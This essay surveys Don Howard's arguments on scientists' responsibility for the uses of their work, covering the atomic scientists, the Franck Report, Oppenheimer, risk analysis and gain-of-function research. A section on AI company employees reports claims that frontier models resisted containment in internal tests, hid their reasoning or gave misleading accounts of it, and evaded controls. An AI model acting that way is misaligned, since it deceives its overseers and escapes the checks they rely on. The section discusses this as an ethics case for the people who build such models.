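# Don Howard on the social responsibility of scientists and technologists

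## Howard's question and the atomic scientists

Don Howard is a philosopher and historian of physics who argues that scientists and engineers have moral duties concerning how others use their work. He took a first degree in physics at Michigan State University in 1971 and a doctorate in philosophy at Boston University in 1979. He became known for his scholarship on Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr, partly as an editor of Einstein's collected papers. According to his University of Notre Dame staff profile, *Don Howard*, he formerly directed the university's Reilly Center for Science, Technology, and Values and has taught courses on the moral choices of atomic scientists during the Second World War and the Cold War. He joined Notre Dame as a professor in 1997, and his entry in the university's directory of experts for journalists, Notre Dame News' *Don Howard*, still lists him as Professor of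 Philosophy.

The social responsibility of scientists, in the sense that concerns Howard, means their moral duties to society about the effects of scientific and technical work, beyond the duty to do research honestly and competently. According to a 2013 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, engineering ethics puts the public's health, safety and welfare first, while research ethics gives priority to the proper conduct of research, so a young scientist could easily conclude that protecting the public is mainly someone else's job. Howard asks a question that research ethics tends to neglect, which is what responsibility scientists and engineers bear for what others do with something they helped to make. This question is harder than that of honest conduct because somebody else usually decides to use the work.

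Howard set out a premise for his answer in the Arthur J. Schmitt Lecture at Notre Dame on April 21, 2009. According to the host centre's account, *Science and the Human Good* (2009), he argued that science takes place within a culture, a politics and an economy, so values are essential in deciding where research money goes and in shaping research methods. One can infer that if values steer which research gets done, they presumably also steer how people use it, and that scientists cannot treat those uses as neutral and ignore them. Howard's examples in the lecture were Galileo, the physicist Pierre Duhem and Einstein, but when he writes about responsibility for uses, he turns to the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

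### Einstein's letter

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who was working with Enrico Fermi on nuclear chain reactions, enlisted Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reproduces the letter, dated August 2. Einstein wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future. He was less certain that a bomb could be built, but he thought a single one, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. Such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft, he added. He asked Roosevelt to appoint a trusted go-between to keep government departments informed, secure a supply of uranium and find money for the experiments. He also noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over.

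Einstein wrote that he believed it was his "duty" to bring these facts and recommendations to the President. Scientists were therefore already doing in 1939 what Howard admires in the scientists of 1945. They saw a danger that the government did not, and they both reported it and recommended a course of action. That action began what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb.

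Einstein took no part in building the bomb. His biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writes that Einstein knew little of the nuclear physics behind it but was "deeply involved" in writing and revising the letter and in deciding how to get it to Roosevelt. In *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project*, a short essay for the Japanese magazine *Kaizo*, Einstein (1952) reduced his part to "a single act", signing the letter. Isaacson's is probably the more reliable account of how the letter came about, since Einstein was explaining himself to Japanese readers seven years after Hiroshima and had reason to play down his role.

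In the same essay he said he had known how dreadful the danger would be if the experiments succeeded, but had signed because the Germans might be working on the same problem with a good chance of success. He later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger". In 1954, according to The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History*, he told an old friend that signing was the "one great mistake" of his life. His regret rests on the failure of the German programme, which he could not have known about in 1939. It is therefore unclear whether he thought he had reasoned badly or had only been unlucky, and a theory of responsibility for uses has to treat those two cases differently.

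### The Franck Report

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the reason many of the scientists had joined the bomb project. Few people at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, questioned whether to carry on, though CERN Courier names the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a notable exception. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that he doubted the staff had ever worked harder than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

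The organised dissent came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, a civilian body that advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton brought this news to Chicago, and a group under James Franck, a refugee from Germany, formed a seven-member committee to study the question. Its members included Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of its report. They finished on June 11.

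*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) starts from the claim that the American nuclear monopoly could not last. The basic physics was common knowledge, and Russia, given its size, was bound to have uranium. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. A larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because nuclear weapons favour whoever strikes first. The committee saw only two ways out. One was to scatter American industry and the populations of the big cities so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. The other was an international agreement with real controls, which the great powers had reason to want but did not trust each other enough to make. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement, since few governments would believe a country that had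 secretly built such a weapon, suddenly released it, and then proposed to abolish it.

The committee therefore proposed a demonstration before representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It allowed that the United States could still use the bomb on Japan afterwards, perhaps following an ultimatum, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. If international control turned out to be hopeless, the committee thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race early, when America's interest lay in delay and a longer lead. It said that this part of the argument held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". Nearly all of the committee's case is about American security after the war.

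Howard is interested in the preamble. The scientists did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. But they were a small group of citizens aware of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind, and they felt it their duty to urge the government to face the political problems. They wrote that scientists could no longer "disclaim direct responsibility" for the use of their disinterested discoveries, as they had in the past, because the danger was now so much greater.

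In *The Scientist qua Scientist Has a Duty to Advocate and Act*, Howard (2014) calls the Franck Report a model for understanding the scientist's responsibility as a citizen. He was arguing against a climate-change website from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose writers had said that it was not scientists' role to tell people what they should do. He reads Franck's group as holding that scientists, as scientists, must advise and advocate as well as inform, and that this duty came from their expertise. The preamble's wording allows a slightly broader reading. The group speaks there as citizens, and they were set apart partly by their access to a military secret, which an equally expert physicist outside the project would not have had.

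Howard acknowledges that the report failed. Compton forwarded it with a critical covering note, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History doubts that Stimson ever saw it. Manhattan Project officials were angry enough to ink out passages in every copy. Where Franck and colleagues had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", a censor substituted a blander phrase about considerations of military tactics. On June 21 the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier position, which, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*, was that the bomb should be used as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant with other buildings around it. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki three days later.

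### From secret memorandum to public movement

Franck's committee had written under the Espionage Act and could address only the government. Once the project was no longer secret, scientists could also speak to the public. Howard traces the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to the committee's wish to inform the public. Veterans of the project set up the Federation in late 1945 to press for civilian and international control of atomic energy, and Rabinowitch co-founded the *Bulletin* in Chicago that December.

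Einstein was far more active in this period than he had been in the development of the bomb. Soon after the war, he and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to educate the public about atomic energy, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein and the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*. AIP's *Applied Physics Grand Boulevards and the Social Dimension* quotes his 1950 open letter to the new Society for Social Responsibility in Science, in which he wrote that scientists and engineers "carry a particular moral responsibility" because the development of weapons of mass destruction lay within their field. But he had little faith in campaigns against particular weapons. He argued in his *Kaizo* essay that as long as nations prepared for war, they would feel compelled to prepare the most abominable means, so the only remedy was to abolish war itself.

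The same thought appears in the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell made public in London in July 1955. Einstein had signed it in April, days before he died. The signatories urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Scientists, Soviet scientists among them, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. That meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War in regular contact. Rabinowitch became a major figure in the movement. Rotblat led it, and he and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

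### Franck against Oppenheimer

Howard contrasts this tradition with Oppenheimer, and complains that most of the technical community has followed Oppenheimer. He attributes to Oppenheimer the view that scientists as such owe only technical answers to technical questions, which can be called the technical-advice view. His evidence is one sentence, which he takes from Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1958) and introduces with "Oppenheimer wrote". In it, Oppenheimer says he and his colleagues "didn't think that being scientists especially qualified us" to say how the bombs should be used.

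Oppenheimer spoke this sentence on April 12, 1954, while testifying at the hearing over his security clearance, which the Atomic Energy Commission had suspended the previous December. Under questioning by his own lawyer, he was describing advice that he and three other physicists had given in 1945, and he mentioned that he had not been able to review the document.

The surviving document, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), is dated June 16, 1945. It came from the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, whose members were Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer, with Oppenheimer signing for all four. The panel members did disclaim any "special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power, but only after answering the question of use in moral and political terms. They recognised an "obligation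 to our nation to use the weapons" to help save American lives, and recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work beforehand. They reported that their colleagues disagreed among themselves, placed themselves closer to those who favoured immediate military use, and concluded, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

This is advocacy, with much the same disclaimer as the Franck Report. Both groups denied having any authority over policy, described themselves as among the few citizens who had been in a position to think about the matter, and then told the government what to do. In June 1945 they differed mostly in the advice itself, and here they were partly addressing different questions. The panel said it could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war". Franck's committee had wanted a demonstration chiefly to make a post-war agreement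 possible, and whether it would also make Japan surrender was secondary.

Howard's reading has some basis. In 1954 Oppenheimer told the hearing that the panel's answer was "characteristic of how technical people should answer questions", which is close to the technical-advice view. But he remembered the answer as more reticent than it was. In his summary he included the disclaimer, the division of opinion and the doubt that a "firecracker over a desert" would impress anyone, but left out the recommendation of direct military use. He was defending his loyalty and may also have found it convenient to appear as a modest technician, though that is conjecture. Even so, he said the panel's overriding considerations were saving lives and the stability of the post-war world, which are not technical matters.

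Oppenheimer's conduct after Hiroshima fits the technical-advice view no better. On August 17, 1945, the same four men answered a request for a report on future atomic research with *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), again signed by Oppenheimer. The letter went beyond the technical question and urged Stimson to take political steps to make future wars impossible. A few years later, in an article quoted in Time's *Science Expiation*, Oppenheimer wrote of a "troubled sense of responsibility" among those who had worked on atomic energy for military purposes.

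Oppenheimer still differed from Franck on when a scientist should speak. The Interim Committee had asked the panel for its opinion, whereas Franck's group had taken up the question because its members thought they must. Oppenheimer's position is clearest in the case of the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, which Oppenheimer chaired, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build it, for reasons he later described as technical "as well as others". He told the 1954 hearing that the Commission had asked questions "to which we had a duty to respond". After President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead, the committee turned to the technical problems and, in Oppenheimer's words, "never again raised the question of the wisdom of the policy".

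## The argument from expertise to a duty to act

Howard's case against the technical-advice view does not depend on whether Oppenheimer held it. He makes that case most directly in a March 2014 blog post criticising the climate-change website of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Howard acknowledges the difficult politics around such an organisation but still calls its refusal to tell people what to do "an evasion of responsibility". The website's writers accepted a professional responsibility to make sure people understood the science, so the dispute is over whether scientists must also recommend a course of action.

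Howard does not number his steps, but his reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. People whose distinctive expertise bears on a grave danger have an obligation to act on it.
2. Scientists and engineers sometimes have such expertise about dangers to a whole society.
3. In extraordinary circumstances, acting on it means advising and advocating as well as informing.
4. Nothing in scientific objectivity cancels the obligation.
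5. Therefore scientists, as scientists, sometimes have a duty to tell people what they should do.

Howard says that everyone already accepts the opening principle in other settings. For example, people expect an emergency medical technician to help a heart attack victim even when she is off duty, because she has knowledge and skills that most of them lack. Since she is off duty, the obligation cannot come from her contract. Howard suggests thinking of scientists and engineers as "intellectual first responders". He says only that there is "no easy argument" from objectivity to a disavowal of such obligations, which leaves open whether a more difficult argument could succeed.

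Howard gives the least support to the step from acting to advocating. He accepts a boundary between science and advocacy in day-to-day work, and thinks institutions and professions are right to enforce it. He finds it obvious that extraordinary circumstances might require scientists to cross it, but he does not say what makes circumstances extraordinary. Franck's group had a few weeks to act, and hardly anyone outside the project knew there was anything to discuss. Climate change has been under way, and publicly discussed, for decades. If it counts as extraordinary, the boundary might hardly ever apply to a climate scientist during her whole career.

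The analogy with a medic does not establish that scientists have a duty of advocacy. A medic is trained in the remedy, whereas a climate scientist is trained mostly in the diagnosis, and the remedies involve taxes, energy markets and treaties. Taken strictly, the analogy supports a duty to do what one's training equips one to do, which for many scientists would mean raising the alarm and explaining the evidence. To argue for a duty of advocacy, Howard needs a further premise, for example that a warning without a recommendation tends to achieve nothing. That premise is plausible in some cases but would need to be shown in each.

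### Knowing about a danger and having helped to make it

The medic also did not cause the heart attack. Her duty comes from what she knows and can do, so the analogy supports a duty to warn based on knowledge. That duty would apply equally to a scientist who had no part in creating the danger. Responsibility for how something is used is a separate claim, because it depends on having helped to make it. A person can have that responsibility without the duty to warn. For example, a chemist who once contributed to a poison gas and then left the field might be answerable for its use while knowing nothing that others do not.

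Howard's 2014 argument starts from expertise, but he also wants to claim that scientists are responsible for how their work is used. He returned to the subject in *The Obligation to Act* (2021), published in American Scientist. In its opening paragraph, the only part available without a login or subscription, he asks whether scientists and engineers are morally responsible, individually and collectively, for the uses of their work, and what kind of action would fulfil that responsibility. He takes his starting point from the technology ethicist Shannon Vallor, who coined the term "acute technosocial opacity" for the growing difficulty of anticipating what new technologies will do. The Federation of American Scientists makes a stronger claim about uses. In a gala programme, FAS (2016) described its founding belief that technically trained people have an "ethical obligation to ensure" that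 the fruits of their work benefit humankind. That is harder to fulfil than a duty to warn, which almost any scientist could meet, because hardly any scientist could ensure such a benefit alone.

To show that makers are responsible for how others use their work, the argument needs a premise that connects them to those later decisions. Heather Douglas (2003) supplies part of this premise in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*. She argues that people are to blame for harms they intend or risk recklessly or negligently, but that merely playing a causal part in a harm is not enough for blame. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one without realising it but should have realised. Someone who burns brush off a field in a dry summer is reckless if he knows the fire may spread and does not care, and negligent if he never thinks about it.

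David Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, applies a similar test to dangerous research. He attacks what he calls the "scientific firewall", the idea that scientists may investigate anything and that only engineers and politicians are responsible for the results. He holds that scientists are morally culpable for the uses of their discoveries when they understand the possible harm and how likely it is. Together, his view and Douglas's supply the missing premise that someone who helps to make a thing, and who knows or ought to know that it creates an unreasonable risk, shares the blame if others use it to do that harm.

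Koepsell's main historical case is smallpox. After vaccination eliminated the disease in nature, the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen stocks of the virus, and some scientists argued against destroying them because they wanted to keep studying it. Koepsell says the Soviet Union then mass-produced the virus as a weapon. He holds that scientists cannot be immune from the moral implications of having preserved the stocks. But he concedes that both governments may have had ulterior motives for keeping them, in which case the scientists' arguments may have made no difference. Even if the premise about blame is correct, it can be hard to apply, because it requires knowing what effect a contribution had.

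The premise does help settle whether Einstein reasoned badly or was only unlucky when he signed the letter to Roosevelt. If the risk was reasonable given what he could know in 1939, the discovery that the German programme had failed did not make it reckless. On this account he was unlucky, and his later regret is not evidence that he was at fault.

The two claims also call for different conduct. Responsibility for how work is used is mainly a reason to hold back. Koepsell wants scientists to refuse work whose only or most likely application is harmful, and at least to refrain from spreading sufficiently deadly knowledge. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that the InterAcademy Panel, a body of national science academies, took a similar position in a 2005 statement endorsed by academies from more than 60 countries. The panel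 said that scientists should consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work and refuse research that has only harmful ones. Someone who merely knows about a danger has no such work to refuse and can only speak out. Stephanie Bird, in *Socially Responsible Science Is More than "Good Science"*, describes the Uppsala Code for scientists, which includes both refraining and speaking out.

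Arthur Galston understood the dangers of a defoliant that he had also helped to create. As a graduate student in the early 1940s, he found that a synthetic chemical let crops grow in colder climates. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, he learned after the war that military researchers had turned his work into Agent Orange, which American forces sprayed on forests in Vietnam. In 1966 he testified about its long-term toxic effects at a meeting of the American Society of Plant Physiologists, and he sent his report to President Lyndon Johnson. A student working on crops could hardly have foreseen this use, so by Douglas's test he was probably not to blame for the spraying. He still had a duty to warn, because his knowledge alone was enough to create one. Many people would feel that his original discovery added to that duty, but this doesn't follow from either Howard's argument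 or Douglas's.

### Objections to advocacy

The most common worry is that scientists who advocate will damage public trust in science. In *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2020) describes the case of Sherwood Rowland, an atmospheric chemist who predicted that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer and publicly called for controls on them. Some colleagues argued for excluding him from official assessments of ozone science because his activism might make the process look biased, although the panels sometimes included industry scientists. Rowland asked what use it was to have a science good enough to make predictions if scientists then just waited for them to come true.

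Oreskes and her collaborators asked environmental scientists about speaking in public, and many answered that they would lose credibility. The evidence suggested to her that they feared losing it with other scientists, not with the public or politicians. She knows of no sign that the public thought less of the climate modeller James Hansen after he testified to Congress in 1988 and became a public figure, and she mentions his many prizes. This is fairly weak evidence, since prize juries are not the public and people who already wanted action on climate change would naturally admire him. It does not show how he affected people inclined to distrust climate science. Howard's best reply to the worry about credibility is probably the boundary he wants to keep in daily work. A scientist who advocates rarely, and makes clear when she is moving from a finding to a recommendation, gives people less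 reason to doubt the finding. Oreskes illustrates the harm that silence can do by imagining a world in which Rowland and his colleagues only ever published in journals, and a commission discovers their prediction fifty years later, after cataracts, skin cancers and crop failures have spread.

Oreskes herself raises a different objection, that technical knowledge is not political judgement. She accepts what she calls a sentinel obligation, a duty to warn about threats that ordinary people could not otherwise know about. But she thinks natural scientists should usually show restraint about solutions outside their "proximate expertise", meaning the subjects close enough to their own for them to speak with authority. As a geochemist, she would comment on storing carbon dioxide underground but leave carbon pricing to others. Her cautionary example is a group of distinguished physicists who, in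 advising the public, cast doubt on the harms of tobacco and later on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

Howard grants much of this. He thinks expertise gave Franck and Rabinowitch a special responsibility to enter the debate, as citizens who knew far more about the matter than others did, but he does not think it gave them special insight into policy. In *On the Pseudoproblem of Interdisciplinarity*, he is scathing about people who stray into another field without mastering it, including famous physicists who embarrassed themselves as theologians. By that standard, a scientist who wants to recommend a policy should first study it seriously or work with people who have.

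The remaining disagreement depends partly on how far the remedy lies from the diagnosis. Rowland could recommend controlling chlorofluorocarbons because he understood that they were the cause, but climate policy is much further from climate physics. It also depends on whether anyone else can take over. Oreskes wants natural scientists to hand over to other experts, but in June 1945 secrecy left Franck's group with almost nobody to hand over to. This suggests a meaning for "extraordinary circumstances" that Howard does not give, namely that there is a grave danger and nobody better qualified can speak. That meaning fits the Franck Report well but climate change in 2014 less well, because many economists and lawyers were already working on solutions. Howard's argument against the AAAS is therefore weaker than his choice of model makes it look.

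The remaining objection is that no single contributor controls how the work is used. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* uses the term "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may go on promoting knowledge without assessing or preventing its misuse. One defence of that view is that dealing with misuse is somebody else's job. Douglas answers by comparing scientists with defence lawyers, who need not report the past crimes they learn about from clients because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Science has no such arrangement, and some risks are visible only from inside. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, the physicist Hans Bethe investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Douglas doubts that anyone outside the project could have thought of the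 question. Outsiders could take over this duty only if they had authority over research decisions at every stage, and scientists would then lose the autonomy that the objection was meant to protect.

Lack of control can still reduce a person's share of the blame. In the early 1980s, Oreskes worked as a junior geologist for a company developing an Australian ore deposit that contained uranium, and strangers at parties blamed her for nuclear weapons. She concluded that she bore some responsibility, however small, for the consequences of nuclear technologies, so she educated herself about nuclear power.

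A related excuse is that somebody else would have made the thing anyway. Koepsell calls this the "eventual" fallacy, because over a long enough period it would justify any research at all. He proposes a rough test instead. Let R be the risk from the research, L the likelihood that others will independently discover and use the same thing, and P the potential benefit of investigating it now. A scientist may proceed only if

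L + P > R.

Koepsell gives present-day smallpox research R = 90, L = 70 and P = 10, so it fails by ten points. Ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches, gets R = 100, L = 99 and P = 0, and fails by only one. The margin is this narrow because of a flaw in the formula. Koepsell adds L to P, so the likelihood of discovery by others counts in favour of the research even when the research offers no protection. But if there is no defence against ice-nine, the chance that others may find it is no reason to find it first. His numbers also have no common unit. The test is more useful as a prompt to ask whether doing the work now would protect anyone.

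The objection about control applies to responsibility for how scientific work is used. It has little force against a duty to warn, which requires knowledge and some way of being heard. Franck's group, for example, warned about the bomb without having any control over it.

### Professional societies

An association might be able to do some of what an individual cannot. Howard called for such collective action in his 2013 post *Science in the Crosshairs*, about the killing of Iranian technical specialists. Mojtaba Ahmadi, the commander of Iran's Cyber War Headquarters, had just been shot dead, and assassins had attacked five Iranian nuclear scientists since 2007. Many people suspected Israel. Howard argued that these people were not lawful targets because Iran was not then in a state of armed conflict. He warned that if governments and professional bodies stayed silent, such killings could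 gradually become acceptable under customary international law, and Iran could then lawfully retaliate against American specialists. He thought that associations such as the engineers' organisation IEEE and the American Physical Society had "a major responsibility" to make this a public issue and call for an end to the attacks.

This duty cannot rest on expertise as the medic's does, because engineers have no special knowledge of the law of armed conflict and IEEE had not made anything that the assassins used. Howard does not say what it rests on instead, but it seems to be that these associations have a public voice and speak for the people whom the practice endangers. If so, he has two arguments for a duty to act, and the one that applies to associations depends more on their standing than on their knowledge.

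Oreskes's work suggests another reason to involve scientific societies. Unlike doctors and lawyers, most scientists have no clients or licences and few formal codes of conduct, so they are very sensitive to their colleagues' opinions. A society can change what colleagues approve of, and can make a scientist who gives a warning, as Galston did, less isolated. But it can also settle on the most cautious position its members will accept. The AAAS statement that provoked Howard was itself the public position of a scientific society.

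### Employees of AI companies

A current case tests the argument, though the application is not Howard's own. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had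 delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Unlike the medic, many of these employees helped to create the danger they describe, so both claims apply to them. The control objection is also weaker here than it was for Galston. Part of the fear is about what a model might do by itself if its developers cannot control it. This is closer to the brush fire than to Agent Orange, because no outsider has to misuse the model first. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted a similar point, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. An employee who shares the fear but keeps making the models more powerful needs a reason to think the risk is justified. Working on ways to control the models might be such a reason.

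On the technical-advice view, employees should report test results fully and accurately and leave the decision about release to executives. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced misleading accounts of it, so an honest report would also have to explain how little the tests can establish. But the view relies on the right person asking for the advice. In 1945 a government committee asked for it, whereas here the request comes from an employer with a financial interest in the answer.

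On the Franck model, employees would not wait to be asked. They would write down the danger, propose a specific alternative, such as no release until a model passes a stated containment test, and take the proposal to people in government and the company with the power to act on it. They would not necessarily go to the press, since Franck's committee kept within wartime secrecy. But warnings kept within official channels can fail to reach the people who decide. A petition that Szilard circulated that summer gathered 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, another Manhattan Project site, but according to the Nuclear Museum neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. Employees who have good reason to expect that internal channels will fail in the same way have a stronger case for going outside them.

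Confidentiality complicates this because an employee's warning would be valuable for its details of how particular unreleased models behaved, which are also what an employer is most likely to protect. The general danger is already public. Leaders of both companies have discussed it, and in September Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended) wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Koepsell's argument justifies some of the secrecy, since technical details might help others build something equally dangerous. An employee can often respect that and still give a warning, by reporting that containment failed without explaining how.

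Douglas's comparison with lawyers implies that confidentiality can excuse an employee from warning the public if an outside body has both the job of finding out how these models behave and the access to do it. Seeing models only shortly before public release would not be enough, because Mills reports that the companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use.

An employee who resigns may be freer to speak but loses access to new information, while one who stays keeps that access but goes on contributing to the work. A junior tester has only a small share of responsibility for a model, but if she saw it evade its controls, her duty to warn may be stronger than that of a manager who did not. Howard admires scientists who have risked their careers to speak out, but his analogy does not show that they were obliged to, because an off-duty medic does not normally lose her livelihood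 by helping a stranger.

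## Weighing benefits and harms that cannot be foreseen

On Douglas's account, people are to blame only for risks they knew about or should have known about. This seems to excuse scientists entirely in a case Howard raises in his 2014 blog post *On the Moral and Intellectual Bankruptcy of Risk Analysis*. He asks who could have predicted in 1905 that Einstein's discovery of E = mc² contained the potential to annihilate all higher life on Earth. The equation implies that a small mass is equivalent to an enormous energy, but in 1905 nobody knew that atoms had nuclei, let alone that a uranium nucleus could split, so Einstein could not have foreseen a bomb from the equation however diligent he had been.

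Howard holds that ignorance changes the duty but does not remove it. He still endorses the "humble, prudential advice" to think before acting, consider the possible consequences and weigh the odds as well as one can. To prudence he adds honesty and perseverance. He does not explain why he picks these two, but honesty may matter because people who want a project to go ahead have a motive to overlook its dangers, and perseverance because some dangers become apparent only years after the work is finished. On this account, Einstein did nothing wrong in 1905, and by 1939, when Szilard told him about chain reactions, he had information he could act on.

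Howard's other example, penicillin, supports the case for perseverance better than the case for ignorance. He says nobody in the 1930s could have foreseen that the drug would help to produce resistant bacteria. But Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture of December 1945 that doses too small to kill microbes could make them resistant. That was early enough for doctors to have been more careful.

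Howard thinks the effects of technology are getting harder to foresee. In American Scientist he uses Vallor's term "acute technosocial opacity" for this difficulty. The opacity is "technosocial" because it concerns how a technology and a society will change each other, rather than whether a device will work. It is "acute" because the pace of change leaves less time to learn from one technology before the next arrives. The opacity hides good effects as well as bad ones. Howard agrees with Vallor that the right response is to be more alert to consequences.

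Howard does not say how hard one must look for possible harms. A sensible standard would be to look harder the more damage the work might do. But applying this standard requires at least a rough estimate of the damage, and Howard is very suspicious of the usual method of making one.

### The attack on risk analysis

Risk analysis compares options by their expected results. An analyst lists the possible outcomes of an option, gives each a probability p and a value u (negative for a harm), and adds up the products:

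expected value = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

The option with the highest total wins. Howard attacks each ingredient in turn.

Howard starts with the values, arguing that there is no objective scale on which to compare chronic pain with the fear of torture, or a full stomach with warmth on a winter night. The method also leaves open whose suffering counts. Most people would give future generations some weight, but if an analyst includes enough of them, the concerns of people now alive count for almost nothing in the total. Howard himself sometimes gives weight to very distant generations. *The Moral Imperative of a Permanent, Human Presence on the Moon, Mars, and Beyond* argues for settling other worlds partly for the sake of descendants millions of years from now.

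Howard next argues that the list of outcomes is incomplete. Obvious, near-term consequences are a vanishingly small part of everything an action will eventually cause, and history suggests that people miss many of the most important ones. This is true, but it matters less than it seems to when choosing between options. The possibility of unknown disasters should affect the choice only if the analyst has some reason to think that one option is more likely to cause them.

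Howard accepts probability estimates that rest on plenty of data, such as the risk of injury in a five-mile drive on a sunny day. For one-of-a-kind events there are no data, and he thinks theory cannot substitute for them because theories need data too. This goes too far. Bethe had no data on nuclear explosions, but he used well-tested physics about the processes involved to work out that one would not ignite the atmosphere. Howard seems to accept this kind of reasoning later in the same post, where he recommends more calculation and modelling to put bounds on the probability that the particle collider at CERN might create a black hole that swallows the Earth.

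Howard is also inconsistent about a more ordinary risk. In the post on risk analysis, he asks whether pipelines would be safer than trains for moving oil and answers, "Who knows?" But in a post from about the same time defending the Keystone pipeline, he says that pipelines are "indisputably" safer. He supports this claim by comparing recent spills and deaths, which is a simple risk analysis.

Howard concludes that analysts can adjust the values, the list or the probabilities to get any result they like, and that people often use the mathematics to silence sceptics. For rare events, he says, such arguments "are always bad arguments". But people can also slant an argument made in words. A calculation at least requires its author to write down the assumptions, so an opponent can find the one that determines the result.

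### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Howard wrote the post after joining a dispute about gain-of-function research on influenza. This research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as easier transmission, in order to study it. The dispute began over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it. In 2014, Howard and two microbiologists, Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, defended the value of this work in an *mBio* editorial, *An Epistemological Perspective on the Value of Gain-of-Function Experiments*. They later went further in *The Silver Lining in Gain-of-Function Experiments with Pathogens of Pandemic Potential*, arguing that the experiments had already produced important information that no other source could provide, and that the moral arguments against them were less compelling.

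On the other side were the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a health-security specialist. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported a pause in American funding and worked out an illustrative risk:

1. American high-security laboratories had recorded 4 accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year.
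2. Models put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%.
3. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.
4. A flu pandemic infects 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion, and this one might kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. That comes to between roughly 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The article as first printed gave 2 million and 1.4 billion, which does not match its own inputs.)

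The expected toll is then very roughly 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Most of this range comes from the fatality rate, which nobody can know for a virus that does not yet exist. A second set of records, from a US government institute's laboratories, suggested about one infection per 100 worker-years and a still higher risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the numbers for others to challenge. They noted, for example, that most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, but that accidents may be more common in countries with looser standards.

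Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam whose group had done some of the ferret experiments, responded in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) with an estimate of about one case of onward transmission in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. The two sides' estimates therefore differed by a factor of more than a million. No laboratory could confirm a figure like Fouchier's from its records. It presumably comes from multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and one careless worker might defeat several at once.

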